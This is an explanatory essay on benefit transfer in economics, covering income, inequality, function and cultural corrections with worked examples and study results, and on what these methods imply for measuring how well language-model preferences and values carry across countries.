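Wiśniewska and colleagues divided the raw Polish figure of 155 zloty by 3.28, the average ratio between the two measures in an earlier meta-analysis covering all kinds of goods, to get 47 zloty. The same meta-analysis has a ratio of 3.93 for public goods unrelated to health, safety or the environment, which arguably fits theatre better. With that ratio, the errors of the best method rise to 21 and 16 per cent. Had they not divided at all, the unit transfer from Poland at the PPP rate would have predicted about 570 kroner for Denmark, an error of about 160 per cent, so the choice of ratio matters as much as the choice of transfer method.

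The surveys also defined income differently, since only the Danish figures adjust household income for household size. The comparison covers only two countries, both with heavily subsidised theatres, so the ranking of the five methods could easily change elsewhere.

Wiśniewska and colleagues' deeper doubt about their own result is that respondents may have been expressing general support for theatre as an institution, rather than working out what a given amount of theatre was worth to them. Some of the evidence supports this. Polish respondents wanted about the same compensation for a 25 per cent cut as for a 50 per cent cut. In separate Danish research, people who never went to the theatre gave valuations that did not vary with how much theatre was available locally. If Danes and Poles share a norm that theatre deserves public money, their answers will agree after a price correction even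 if they do not measure economic value.

### Correcting for inequality

The formula uses average incomes, but two countries with the same average can have very different income distributions. Suppose each person's WTP is proportional to the square root of their income, an elasticity of 0.5. In one village, two people each earn 50. In another, one earns 10 and the other 90. The average of the square roots is 7.1 in the equal village and 6.3 in the unequal one, so the unequal village would pay about 11 per cent less in total. The two villages would pay the same if the elasticity were 1, and the unequal village would pay more if it were above 1.

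In *Income inequality and willingness to pay for environmental public goods*, Baumgärtner, Drupp and colleagues generalized this result and derived correction factors from it. In their model, inequality lowers a society's total willingness to pay for an environmental good when people can readily substitute manufactured goods for it, and raises total willingness to pay when the two complement each other.

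*Testing structural benefit transfer* (Meya, Drupp and Hanley, 2021) applies the correction for income inequality to a water quality survey run in several countries. The correction reduced transfer errors by an average of only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, much less than correcting for average income did. An earlier version of the paper, *Income inequality and the international transfer of environmental values* (2018), reports reductions of up to 33 points in some transfers to countries with more inequality than the study country. The correction is hardly worth making for most transfers, but an analyst moving a value from an equal country to a very unequal one should probably check its effect.

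### Which questions have a budget behind them

All these corrections work only if people answer within a budget, so that their answers are limited by their income and would change with it in a roughly predictable way. Some questions people ask an AI adviser meet this condition. A user might ask whether to buy a device that costs $100 and lowers the risk of death by 1 in 10,000. At a VSL of $7 million, the reduction is worth $700, and the adviser should recommend the device. For an average person in a country with a tenth of the income, the reduction is worth $221 if the elasticity is 0.5 and $70 if it is 1, so the right advice depends on the elasticity, which economists have not determined precisely. If the device cost $400, it would be too expensive for that person at either elasticity, so the uncertainty would not affect the advice.

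An adviser that knows the user's income can use it instead of a national average, but it then needs a different income elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman's estimate within the US was little more than half their estimate for other countries. A developer who applied the international figure to rich and poor users in one American city would probably exaggerate the difference between their values.

Ordinary spending decisions and many safety decisions have a budget of this kind. So does insurance, but the effect of income is harder to predict. A poorer household can afford less in premiums, but an uninsured loss of $1,000 would also hurt it more, so its willingness to pay for cover might fall by less than its income, or even rise. The elasticity would have to come from research on insurance, since neither the mortality figure nor the ecosystem figure obviously applies.

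People give up no money when they answer most moral and political questions, such as whether assisted dying is wrong or whether a government should restrict offensive speech. If 70 per cent of a study population says yes to such a question, multiplying that figure by a ratio of incomes produces a meaningless number. Income may still predict people's opinions, but researchers would have to measure its effect separately for each question. They would have no reason to expect opinions to change in proportion to income, or even in the same direction each time.

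Some political questions involve a price, such as how much tax to pay for theatres. The Danish and Polish surveys suggest that people may treat even these partly as a matter of principle. Preference data for language models usually include no prices, so a developer who wants to adapt raters' preference for cautious answers to a poorer country has no income elasticity to apply.

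## Transferring a value function instead of a single number

The income formula corrects for one difference between two populations, but they may also differ in how dirty their rivers are, how far people live from the water and what other places they can visit instead. Function transfer is meant to correct for several such differences at once by transferring an equation rather than a single number.

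### How a function transfer works

The analyst starts with the original survey, which records each household's WTP and some of its characteristics, and fits an equation that predicts WTP from those characteristics. For British households and a cleaner river, a simple hypothetical equation might be

WTP = 18 + 0.4 × income − 0.2 × distance

WTP is in pounds a year, income in thousands of pounds and distance to the river in kilometres. The coefficients mean that households would pay 40p more for each extra £1,000 of income and 20p less for each extra kilometre. If the average household earns £35,000 and lives 10 kilometres from the river, the equation gives 18 + 14 − 2 = £30, which is the survey's mean.

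The analyst then keeps the coefficients and replaces the British averages with those of the policy population. If households there earn £10,000 and live 5 kilometres from their river, the prediction is 18 + 4 − 1 = £21. An uncorrected unit transfer would give £30.

The analyst has to know every characteristic in the equation for both populations. MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine ecosystems, includes this condition in its definition of the method. The condition rules out many useful variables. For example, swimmers might be willing to pay twice as much as other people for a clean river, but the analyst can use that difference only if someone has counted the swimmers in the policy country.

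Function transfer also assumes that the coefficients are the same in both populations. To see what happens when they aren't, suppose the equation has a single characteristic x. Let a be the constant and b the coefficient, with s for the study population and p for the policy population. Measured in money, as the transferred value minus the true one, the errors are

function transfer error = (a_s − a_p) + (b_s − b_p) × x_p

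unit transfer error = function transfer error + b_s × (x_s − x_p)

A function transfer therefore removes the error from differences in characteristics, but not the error that arises when people with the same characteristics have different values. If both errors go in the same direction, the function transfer is more accurate than the unit transfer. If they go in opposite directions, they partly cancel out in the unit transfer, so removing one can make the result worse.

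In the example, suppose the policy households are poorer than the British ones but much more attached to their river, and would pay £27. The unit transfer of £30 is then 11 per cent too high, and the function transfer of £21 is 22 per cent too low. If they would pay only £18, the unit transfer is 67 per cent too high and the function transfer only 17 per cent too high. The analyst cannot tell which case applies without surveying the policy population.

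### One river survey in five countries

The studies described so far give mixed results for function transfer. It did not improve on unit transfer in the five-country health survey by Ready and colleagues, but it came within 6 per cent for Danish and Polish theatres. Bateman and colleagues reasoned that transferring a simple mean should be more accurate between similar populations, and transferring a function more accurate between dissimilar ones. They also argued that a function should contain only variables with a basis in economic theory. In theory, for instance, people will pay more if they are richer, if the improvement is larger and if they live closer to it.

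To test these ideas, the researchers ran the same survey on river quality in Belgium, Denmark, Lithuania, Norway and the UK, and collected 3,589 questionnaires. Lithuania was much poorer than the other four countries. They treated each country in turn as the policy population and predicted its value from the other countries' data.

| Policy country | Error when transferring the mean | Error with the theory-based function |
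|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 465% | 10% |
| UK | 60% | 31% |
| Belgium | 37% | 44% |
| Norway | 34% | 78% |
| Denmark | 17% | 35% |

Bateman and colleagues report an average error of 121 per cent for transferring the mean and 40 per cent for transferring the function. (The five figures for the mean actually average 123 per cent.) The function's average error is about a third as large, but using the function made the prediction worse in three of the five countries, including Norway and Denmark, where the error more than doubled.

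Lithuania accounts for almost all of the improvement. An error of 465 per cent has to be an overestimate, so if Lithuanian households would pay €10 a year, the transferred mean would be €56.50, while the function would give €9 or €11. That is a very large gain for an agency deciding what to charge Lithuanians for cleaner rivers. But the median error across the five countries fell only from 37 to 35 per cent. An agency that looked only at the average error would adopt the function everywhere and make its estimates for Belgium, Norway and Denmark less accurate.

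Bateman and colleagues also repeated the comparison without Lithuania, and tried a longer function that added age and urban residence to the theory-based variables.

| Average error | Mean | Theory-based function | Function with age and urban residence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 121% | 40% | 58% |
| Without Lithuania | 37% | 64% | 64% |

Among the four richer countries, transferring the mean was clearly better, as the rule predicts. The function's errors for these countries were even larger than when Lithuania was in the data, when they averaged 47 per cent (see the country table). Including Lithuania probably helped the equation capture how WTP changes between rich and poor countries. Without it, the coefficient on income depends mainly on differences between rich and poor households within each country, which may follow a different pattern.

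Following the rule would do better than using either method throughout. Using the function for Lithuania and the mean for the other countries would give an average error of about 32 per cent. But the rule does not specify how different two populations must be before the function becomes the better choice. The UK would count as similar to Belgium or Denmark by most standards, yet the function still halved the error for the UK. The evidence also covers only one good and five countries, and the case for using functions between dissimilar populations depends here on the one country that was clearly dissimilar.

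### Why a better fit can give worse predictions

Adding age and urban residence improved the equation's fit to the survey data but raised the average error from 40 to 58 per cent. A variable can predict WTP well in one population for reasons that do not hold in another. City dwellers in one country might pay more for a clean river because they have few parks, while in a second country the cities have plenty of parks and the people who swim and fish live in villages. An equation fitted in the first country would raise the estimate for city dwellers in the second when it should lower it.

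Income is a safer choice because people everywhere have to pay out of what they have. There is no comparable reason to expect older people to value a river more or less than younger ones. Still, the evidence that including variables like age increases error is weaker than the first comparison suggests, because the longer function and the theory-based one had the same average error when Lithuania was excluded.

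A language model that adapts its answers to a user's characteristics could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that older British raters prefer longer answers, and trains a model to give older users longer answers. If the preference comes from something particular to Britain, older users in Brazil will get long answers they don't want. Testing the model on more British raters would not reveal the problem, because the pattern holds among them.

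An equation with the right variables can still have the wrong functional form. In the hypothetical British equation, WTP rises with income along a straight line. An analyst could instead fit a constant income elasticity. An elasticity of 0.47 gives the same slope at the British average, and the two forms might fit about equally well within the range of British incomes. But for households with a tenth of the average British income and the same distance to the river, the straight line predicts a WTP of £17.40 and the constant elasticity predicts £10.20.

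Czajkowski, Ahtiainen and colleagues (2017), in *Choosing a Functional Form for an International Benefit Transfer*, tested how much this choice matters. They used identical surveys, run at the same time in the nine countries around the Baltic Sea, in which more than 10,500 people said what they would pay to reduce the pollution that feeds algae in the sea. Respondents were valuing nearly the same good because their countries share the sea, but their incomes differed greatly.

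Some function shapes fitted the survey data better than others, but a better fit did not reliably reduce transfer errors. The most accurate method was a unit transfer adjusted for income with an elasticity of 1. Adding variables or choosing a different shape made the transfers worse. An earlier version of the work, *Performance of different approaches in international benefit transfer* (Ahtiainen, Artell and colleagues, 2015), suggests using the income-adjusted unit transfer as the standard for quick estimates and the baseline for judging more complicated functions.

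An income elasticity of 1 worked best between the countries, even though the elasticities within them were only 0.1 to 0.5. A function fitted to households in one country would therefore correct far too little for income when applied to a much poorer country. Czajkowski and colleagues conclude that relationships observed within a country, or even within a group of countries, may not hold between countries.

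This changes how to read the rule about dissimilar populations. The Baltic countries had dissimilar incomes, and a function with several variables still performed worse than a mean adjusted only for income. But that adjusted mean is itself a very simple function, with one variable and a coefficient that the analyst assumes rather than estimates. Bateman and colleagues found a large gain for Lithuania when they compared a function with a mean that was not adjusted for income. Adjusting the mean might have achieved part of that gain.

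*Distance decay and regional statistics in international benefit transfer* provides similar evidence from finer geographical data, using a survey of water quality in five countries and official statistics for regions of different sizes. Unit transfers had the smallest errors on average. Among the function transfers, those that accounted for where people lived did better than those that didn't.

### Correcting for culture

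Two populations with the same incomes and equally dirty rivers may still value clean water differently because of their culture. Hynes, Norton and Hanley, in *Accounting for Cultural Dimensions in Estimating the Value of Coastal Zone Ecosystem Services*, tried to correct for such differences. They wanted to value the coast of Galway Bay in western Ireland, where little valuation research existed, so they gathered 169 estimates from 95 studies around the world, nearly half of them American.

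Their data on culture came from GLOBE, a research project on leadership and organisations that questioned 17,000 people in 62 societies. GLOBE gave each society a score from 1 to 7 on nine attributes. Hynes and colleagues judged three of these irrelevant to environmental values, namely gender egalitarianism and two kinds of collectivism. They kept the other six:

- performance orientation, which is high where people value competition and material success
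- future orientation, which is high where people save and plan for the long term
- humane orientation, which is high where people value altruism and generosity
- assertiveness, which is high where people seek control over their environment
- power distance, which is high where only a few people have access to resources
- uncertainty avoidance, which is high where people want rules and resist change

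For performance orientation, assertiveness and power distance, they reversed the scale, so that a higher number always meant that a society was likely to value the environment more. They then added up the six scores and calculated

C = Ireland's total / the study country's total

transferred value = original value × (Irish income / study country's income) × C

The index C is 1.06 for the US and 0.90 for Denmark. An analyst transferring values to Ireland therefore raises an American value by 6 per cent and lowers a Danish value by 10 per cent, in addition to any adjustment for income.

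Correcting for culture made little difference once the values had been corrected for income. The estimated value of the services of the bay's coast and waters was €253 million a year with the income correction alone and €265 million with both corrections. For four of the services, Hynes and colleagues could compare the transferred values with surveys from Galway Bay.

| Service | Error with no correction | With income correction | With income and culture corrections |
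|---|---|---|---|
| Recreation on beaches | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| Preserving life on the seabed | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Controlling pollution on beaches | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Limiting excess nutrients in the sea | 74% | 60% | 53% |

The four errors averaged 48 per cent with no correction, 42 per cent after correcting for income, and 39 per cent after correcting for both income and culture. Correcting for culture alone would have raised the average to 58 per cent.

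Hynes and colleagues warn against concluding that culture does not matter. About 85 per cent of their estimates came from GLOBE's Anglo cluster, which includes Ireland, England, the US, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. These countries have similar scores, so the index was close to 1 for most of the values transferred. Hynes and colleagues expect a larger effect when analysts transfer mostly Anglo values to a country such as Colombia, El Salvador or South Korea.

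The way Hynes and colleagues built their index also limits how large that effect can be. Each total is the sum of six averages on a seven-point scale, so two totals are rarely far apart. Across the countries for which they list an index, it ranges only from 0.90 for Denmark to 1.23 for Hungary, whereas the income correction for India is a factor of 13.7. For South Korea, they recommend multiplying values by 0.85 before transferring them to China or Japan. That would reduce an overestimate of 97 per cent to 67 per cent, which is still a large error.

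Adding up the scores also hides differences, because a high score on one attribute can cancel a low score on another. China and Japan both have an index of 1, so the method treats them as culturally identical to Ireland. The formula also assumes that a 10 per cent higher total means 10 per cent higher values. A separate regression by Hynes and colleagues found that culture and income each helped to predict the published values, which suggests that culture has some influence of its own. The small effect of the correction may therefore be due as much to the index as to culture.

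### Functions fitted to many studies

Analysts can also estimate the effect of culture from data instead of assuming it, but a survey in one country can't show how values vary with national culture. A meta-analytic function avoids this problem because analysts fit it to published studies from many places. Each row of data is a study's estimate rather than a household's answer, and the variables describe the site, the country and the research method.

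In *Marine recreational ecosystem service value estimation*, Hynes, Ghermandi and colleagues (2018) fitted such a function to 311 values from 96 studies of swimming, fishing, diving and other recreation by the sea. They then added income per head, two of the GLOBE scores and answers to four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The share of the variation that the function explained, adjusted for its number of variables, rose from 39 to 62 per cent, and the average error fell from 181 to 84 per cent.

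These figures look much better than the results for Galway Bay, but they come from predicting the same values the researchers used to fit the equation. Adding variables nearly always improves that kind of prediction. Bateman and colleagues' age and urban variables also improved the fit, but they increased the errors when the function was applied to another country. A proper test would fit the equation without one country's studies and then predict that country's values.

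Some of the coefficients are also hard to believe as effects of culture. Other things being equal, values were about half as high in a country where ten percentage points more people said they would give part of their income to prevent pollution. Values were higher where more people put economic growth ahead of the environment. Hynes, Ghermandi and colleagues suggest that low values may come from respondents who think carefully about their budgets, even in societies where many people are willing to pay something. The survey answers may instead stand in for other differences between countries, in which case the coefficients might not hold for a country outside the data.

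Many of the 96 studies supplied several values, and values from the same study are not independent. In a second model that allowed for this, the evidence for culture was weaker. One of the six measures was no longer statistically significant, and four others were significant only at the 10 per cent level. This model's average error was 149 per cent.

An analyst using a meta-analytic function must also choose a research method for the prediction. In the first model with the cultural measures, contingent valuation studies gave values about 64 per cent lower than studies based on individuals' travel costs, other things being equal. The prediction for a new beach therefore depends on which kind of study the analyst assumes.

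*How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?* (Lindhjem and Navrud, 2008) tested an international function using studies with similar valuation methods, from countries with similar cultures and institutions. The equation explained much of the variation, but transfer errors could still be large.

### Letting the data choose which places to combine

All these methods require the analyst to decide in advance which places belong together. Bayesian model averaging, a statistical method that combines the predictions of many models, makes the choice part of the calculation. Leon-Gonzalez and Scarpa (2008), in *Improving multi-site benefit functions via Bayesian model averaging*, applied it to 42 forests in the UK and Ireland. In their approach, each model assumes that one equation holds for a particular set of forests but not for the rest. The combined prediction is

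predicted WTP = sum over all models of (probability of the model given the data × WTP predicted by the model)

If visitors to a new forest respond to its features much as visitors to 20 others do, the models that group these forests together get high probabilities, and data from the 20 forests improve the estimate for the new one. Otherwise, those models get low probabilities and the outside data have little influence. With 42 forests there are over four trillion possible groups, so the algorithm searches for the probable ones instead of trying them all. Analysts can use the same averaging when unsure which variables to include.

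Leon-Gonzalez and Scarpa found that borrowing data in this way could increase the information in a small local sample about eightfold if the forest was similar enough to some of the others. Interviews with 50 visitors would then be about as informative as interviews with 400. The method still needs those 50 interviews, because without local data the algorithm cannot identify which other forests the new one resembles.

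## What counts as transfer error for a language model

Percentage errors need a scale with a true zero, which money has and reward scores lack, so transfer error for a language model needs a different definition. Kaul and colleagues' median transfer error of 39 per cent therefore does not mean that a language model trained on one population's preferences is 39 per cent misaligned with another.

### Why a percentage error in a reward means nothing

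In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two reward scores affects the predicted choice. Suppose a reward model trained on the study population gives a response a score of 2, and one trained on the policy population gives it a score of 1, an apparent error of 100 per cent. Adding 10 to every score in both models cuts the error to 9 per cent without changing any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores for an answer about medicine and an answer about cooking are therefore not comparable, even within one reward model.

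Percentage errors in score differences are also misleading, even though the differences have a true zero, the point where people split evenly between two responses. Suppose 70 per cent of the study population prefer response A, and 40 per cent of the policy population do. The score differences that fit these shares are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, which makes the error 309 per cent. If 55 per cent of the policy population prefer A instead, the second difference is 0.20 and the error rises to 322 per cent, although the populations are now closer and most people in both prefer A.

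The percentage error in a predicted share depends on which response the analyst counts. If 40 per cent prefer A and the prediction is 70 per cent, the error is 75 per cent. If the analyst counts B instead, the same prediction is 30 per cent when the actual share is 60 per cent, which is an error of 50 per cent. The difference is 30 percentage points either way, so percentage points are the better unit.

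The formula also assumes that it doesn't matter who is answering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as one of several assumptions that are often violated in practice. If a developer pools equal numbers of judgements from the two populations in the first example, the reward model learns that 55 per cent of people prefer A. It would learn the same from a single population in which everyone was nearly indifferent.

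### Separating the population gap from other errors

Transfer error for a language model can be defined as the distance between the model's answers to a question and the policy population's answers to the same question. Three things contribute to the measured distance: the population gap, the model's misfit to the people it was trained on, and noise in the survey that serves as the yardstick. For a question with two answers, let m be the share of the model's answers that favour A, s the share of the study population who do, p the share of the policy population who do, and p̂ the survey's estimate of p. Then

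m − p̂ = (m − s) + (s − p) + (p − p̂)

Only the middle term, the population gap, comes from moving values between populations. The terms can also cancel. Suppose 70 per cent of the study population favour A, the model chooses A 45 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the policy population favour A. The transfer error is then only 5 points. If the developer made the model match the study population exactly, the error would rise to 30 points.

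*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a survey question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. An Anthropic model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians surveyed chose that answer.

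The model's human feedback came mainly from North Americans who roughly matched the US census, so American survey answers can stand in for the raters' own. The model's answer is 40 points from the Americans', 47 from the Turks' and 82 from the Russians'. The 40 points are misfit, which the developer would have to fix even for Americans. Subtracting them leaves a population gap of 7 points for the Turks and 42 for the Russians. This split is rough, because nobody asked the raters this question and the developer also trained the model on a set of written principles.

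### Distances between sets of answers

Many survey questions have more than two answers, so researchers need a single number for how far apart two sets of answers are. The simplest is total variation distance. If p_i and q_i are the shares of two populations that choose answer i, it is

TV = ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. When a question has only two possible answers, it equals the difference between the two percentages, so it is 0.30 for the 70 and 40 per cent in the example.

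Total variation ignores the order of the answers. Suppose two populations answer on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and 20 per cent of one population's answers would have to change to match the other's. Total variation is 0.20 whether those answers move one step, from "agree" to "strongly agree", or three, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Wasserstein distance also depends on how many steps the answers move. Scaled so that its maximum is 1, it is 0.07 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones.

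Durmus and colleagues used a third measure, Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of answers with the average of the two. They subtracted it from 1 to get a similarity score. For shares of 70 and 40 per cent, the similarity is 0.74 with base-2 logarithms and 0.79 with natural logarithms. Such scores can rank countries by how close they are to a model, but a similarity of 0.74 does not mean that 26 per cent of people disagree with the model.

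Distances are easier to interpret next to a human baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), people and models labelled political speeches. The total variation distance between the labels of a group of models and those of people was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between groups of people. The same check would work for values, using the distance between random halves of one country's survey respondents as the baseline.

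Averaging distances over many questions can also hide errors. If half of a population wants lower taxes and half wants better public services, a model can match both figures and still get wrong how many people want both. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a small model answer like particular groups in the World Values Survey. Training the model on text written by members of each group matched the answers to individual questions better. Describing the group in the prompt did slightly better on the correlations between answers, though neither method reproduced them well.

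The distance also depends on the model's task. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave models 59 economics questions from an American opinion survey. The models either answered repeatedly as individual participants or estimated the share of people who would choose each answer. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, was off by an average of 43 points when it answered as participants and 19 when it estimated the shares. Guessing that every answer was equally popular would have been off by 27 points. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, made only estimates, which were off by 14 points. A model can therefore estimate a population's opinions fairly well and still fail to reproduce them when it answers as individual members.

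### When a gap changes the best response

In the example, an adviser that always gives response A suits 70 per cent of the study population but only 40 per cent of the policy population. Always giving B would suit 60 per cent of the policy population, so the avoidable loss from not adjusting the model to the country is 20 percentage points. The other 40 per cent would get the response they like less, but no single national response can suit more people.

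If 55 per cent of the policy population prefer A, there is still a population gap of 15 points, but switching to B would suit only 45 per cent. National adjustment then gains nothing. In general, if q is the share of the policy population who prefer the study population's favourite of two responses,

avoidable loss = 1 − 2q if q is below one half, and 0 otherwise

| Study population preferring A | Policy population preferring A | Population gap | Avoidable loss | Badly served by the best single response |
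|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30 points | 20 points | 40% |
| 70% | 55% | 15 points | 0 | 45% |
| 95% | 55% | 40 points | 0 | 45% |
| 51% | 49% | 2 points | 2 points | 49% |

The largest gap in the table does no harm, and the smallest does little, even though it changes which response is best. In all four cases, far more people are badly served because they disagree with their compatriots than because the model came from another country. To help those who disagree, an adviser would have to learn about the individual user.

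Matching a population's answers exactly is not the best approach for an adviser either. Suppose 40 per cent of the policy population prefer response A and 60 per cent prefer B, and the model gives users A or B at random in those proportions. The distance is then zero, but only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 per cent of users get the response they prefer. Always giving B puts the model 40 points away from the population but gives 60 per cent of users the response they prefer. A small distance is desirable in a model that simulates survey respondents, but an adviser has to choose which response to give each user.

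Errors in cost-benefit analysis work in a similar way. Suppose an agency transfers a value of £30 a year per household for a cleaner river, but households would pay only £21.60. The transferred value is 39 per cent too high. If the project costs £15 per household, it is worth doing at either value and the error does no harm. If it costs £25, the agency approves a project that costs each household £3.40 more than the cleaner river is worth to them. The error matters only if the cost lies between the two values, and the loss is then the difference between the cost and the true value. For a choice between two responses, the threshold is an even split instead of the cost.

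Unlike willingness to pay, the avoidable loss counts how many people prefer each response but not how strongly they prefer it. If the 60 per cent who prefer B barely care and the 40 per cent who prefer A care a great deal, A may still be the better response.

### Noise in the yardstick

Survey samples are often small once researchers divide them into groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts groups with 15 and 350 respondents in the World Values Survey. If 40 per cent of a group really prefer A, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 points with 15 respondents and 2.6 points with 350. With 15 respondents, a model that matched the true share exactly would still appear about 10 points off on average. The paper therefore redraws each group's answers at random 1,000 times and reports the resulting range of distances.

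Sampling error makes populations look further apart than they are, but careless or uncertain answers can make them look closer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had originally called the response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

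Suppose everyone has a settled favourite but names the other response one time in five. Two answers from the same person then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, as in the experiment. If 83 per cent of the study population and 33 per cent of the policy population really prefer A, the reported shares are 70 and 40 per cent. The gap then appears to be 30 points instead of 50, and the avoidable loss 20 points instead of 33. Ten people are too few to establish the error rate, and some may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, unreliable raters would tend to make population gaps look smaller than they are.

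Random slips like these don't reverse a majority in a large sample, but systematic inconsistency can, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. It is unknown whether a reward model trained without those raters would be better.

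Some ratings may reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found a participant in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An analyst who treats such ratings as preferences could find a difference between populations where neither has a preference.

Repeating a question won't always reveal that raters understand it differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning consistently. If the usual meaning differs between two countries, the survey will show a difference between their populations even if people in both want the same things from an adviser. River surveys have the same weakness when respondents picture different things on reading about "good" water.

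### Preferences as evidence of values

A more basic objection is that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct preferences from values such as honesty or health, and the same values can lead to different preferences in different situations. A rater who judges which response better follows an instruction is not judging what would be good for users in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore expect reward models trained on such judgements to generalise poorly to other contexts.

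*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles a lecturer's email. The lecturer values consistency and has always refused to extend deadlines, so the assistant refuses an extension to a student with a family emergency. The lecturer would have granted it, because care for the student matters more to them in a case this serious. The preference transferred badly from one situation to another, even though the lecturer's values had not changed.

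Two populations can share a value and still prefer different responses. People in two countries may care equally about their health, but if only one country has free clinics, its people may prefer advice to see a doctor straight away. Adapting the advice to each country would help, but a developer who concluded that one population cares less about health would probably misjudge which answers it prefers to other health questions.

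The objection limits what a transfer error can show, but it doesn't make the measurement useless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe the preferences that developers collect as information about what people care about. Transfer error is defined here for answers to a particular question, so a small error on one question is only weak evidence that the error will be small on others. Economists face the same limit. In the Danish and Polish theatre surveys, people may have been expressing support for an institution rather than an economic value.

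Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than anyone's preferences. Developers would then transfer standards instead of preferences, but the problem would remain. If people in a few countries negotiate the standards for a model that people elsewhere will use, the two groups may still disagree, and comparing their answers would show where.

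Another objection is that researchers haven't settled what they are measuring. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The figure is approximate, because the reviewers, reading separately, agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined them. A study of transfer error can do without a general definition of values if it reports the exact question people answered. It does need to identify the study population, and 91 per cent of the papers named no specific group whose values the model should follow. Without that information, nobody can separate the population gap from the model's misfit.

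### Answers that change with the wording

A model's measured values can also depend on how researchers ask about them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country a model appears to resemble could therefore depend on the format of the questionnaire.

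Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in one country and in another. Its answers ranked some nationalities above others when it had to favour one side, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair of countries.

These results make the model's misfit hard to measure, but they don't affect the population gap, which is measured from two surveys of people. Surveys of people also have wording problems, as the payment questions in the Pennine Dales comparison showed. For both models and people, researchers can vary the format of each question and report how much the answers change.

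Some newer models give nearly the same answer each time researchers repeat a prompt exactly. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict how 340 people answered two survey questions, ten times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 to 0.77. But a model that gives the same answer every time to an identical prompt can still change its answer when researchers reorder the options.

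Khan and colleagues do not think such evaluations are fundamentally invalid, and they accept that models' values may be stable in narrow settings. For an adviser, the relevant setting is the one in which people use it. Users rarely ask for a number from 1 to 4, and they usually leave the model free to say that it has no preference. A developer can test the model on several wordings of the requests that users in the policy population make, and ask people in that population which responses they prefer.

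## How well one unadjusted model fits different countries

An unadjusted model, the counterpart of an uncorrected unit transfer, gives people in every country the same answers. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues compared one Anthropic model's answers to 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the average answers in each country. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

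Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, so the pattern may not come from its raters, who were mostly North American. The model may have picked it up earlier, from its initial training text, which was mostly in English.

### Ten recent models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, came closest to testing an unadjusted transfer with recent models. They used the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions about trust, climate change, gender equality and what matters to them in life. The researchers put the same questions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times,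 in English and without mentioning any country, and took the model's most common answer. For each respondent and question they calculated

alignment = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of points on the scale

and then averaged over the questions.

Average alignment ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. When Wightman and colleagues combined the models, alignment was highest for Swedes and lowest for Bulgarians, a difference of 0.09. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' answers were therefore about one point further from a typical Bulgarian's than from a typical Swede's. Alignment was generally highest in Scandinavia and central Europe and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries.

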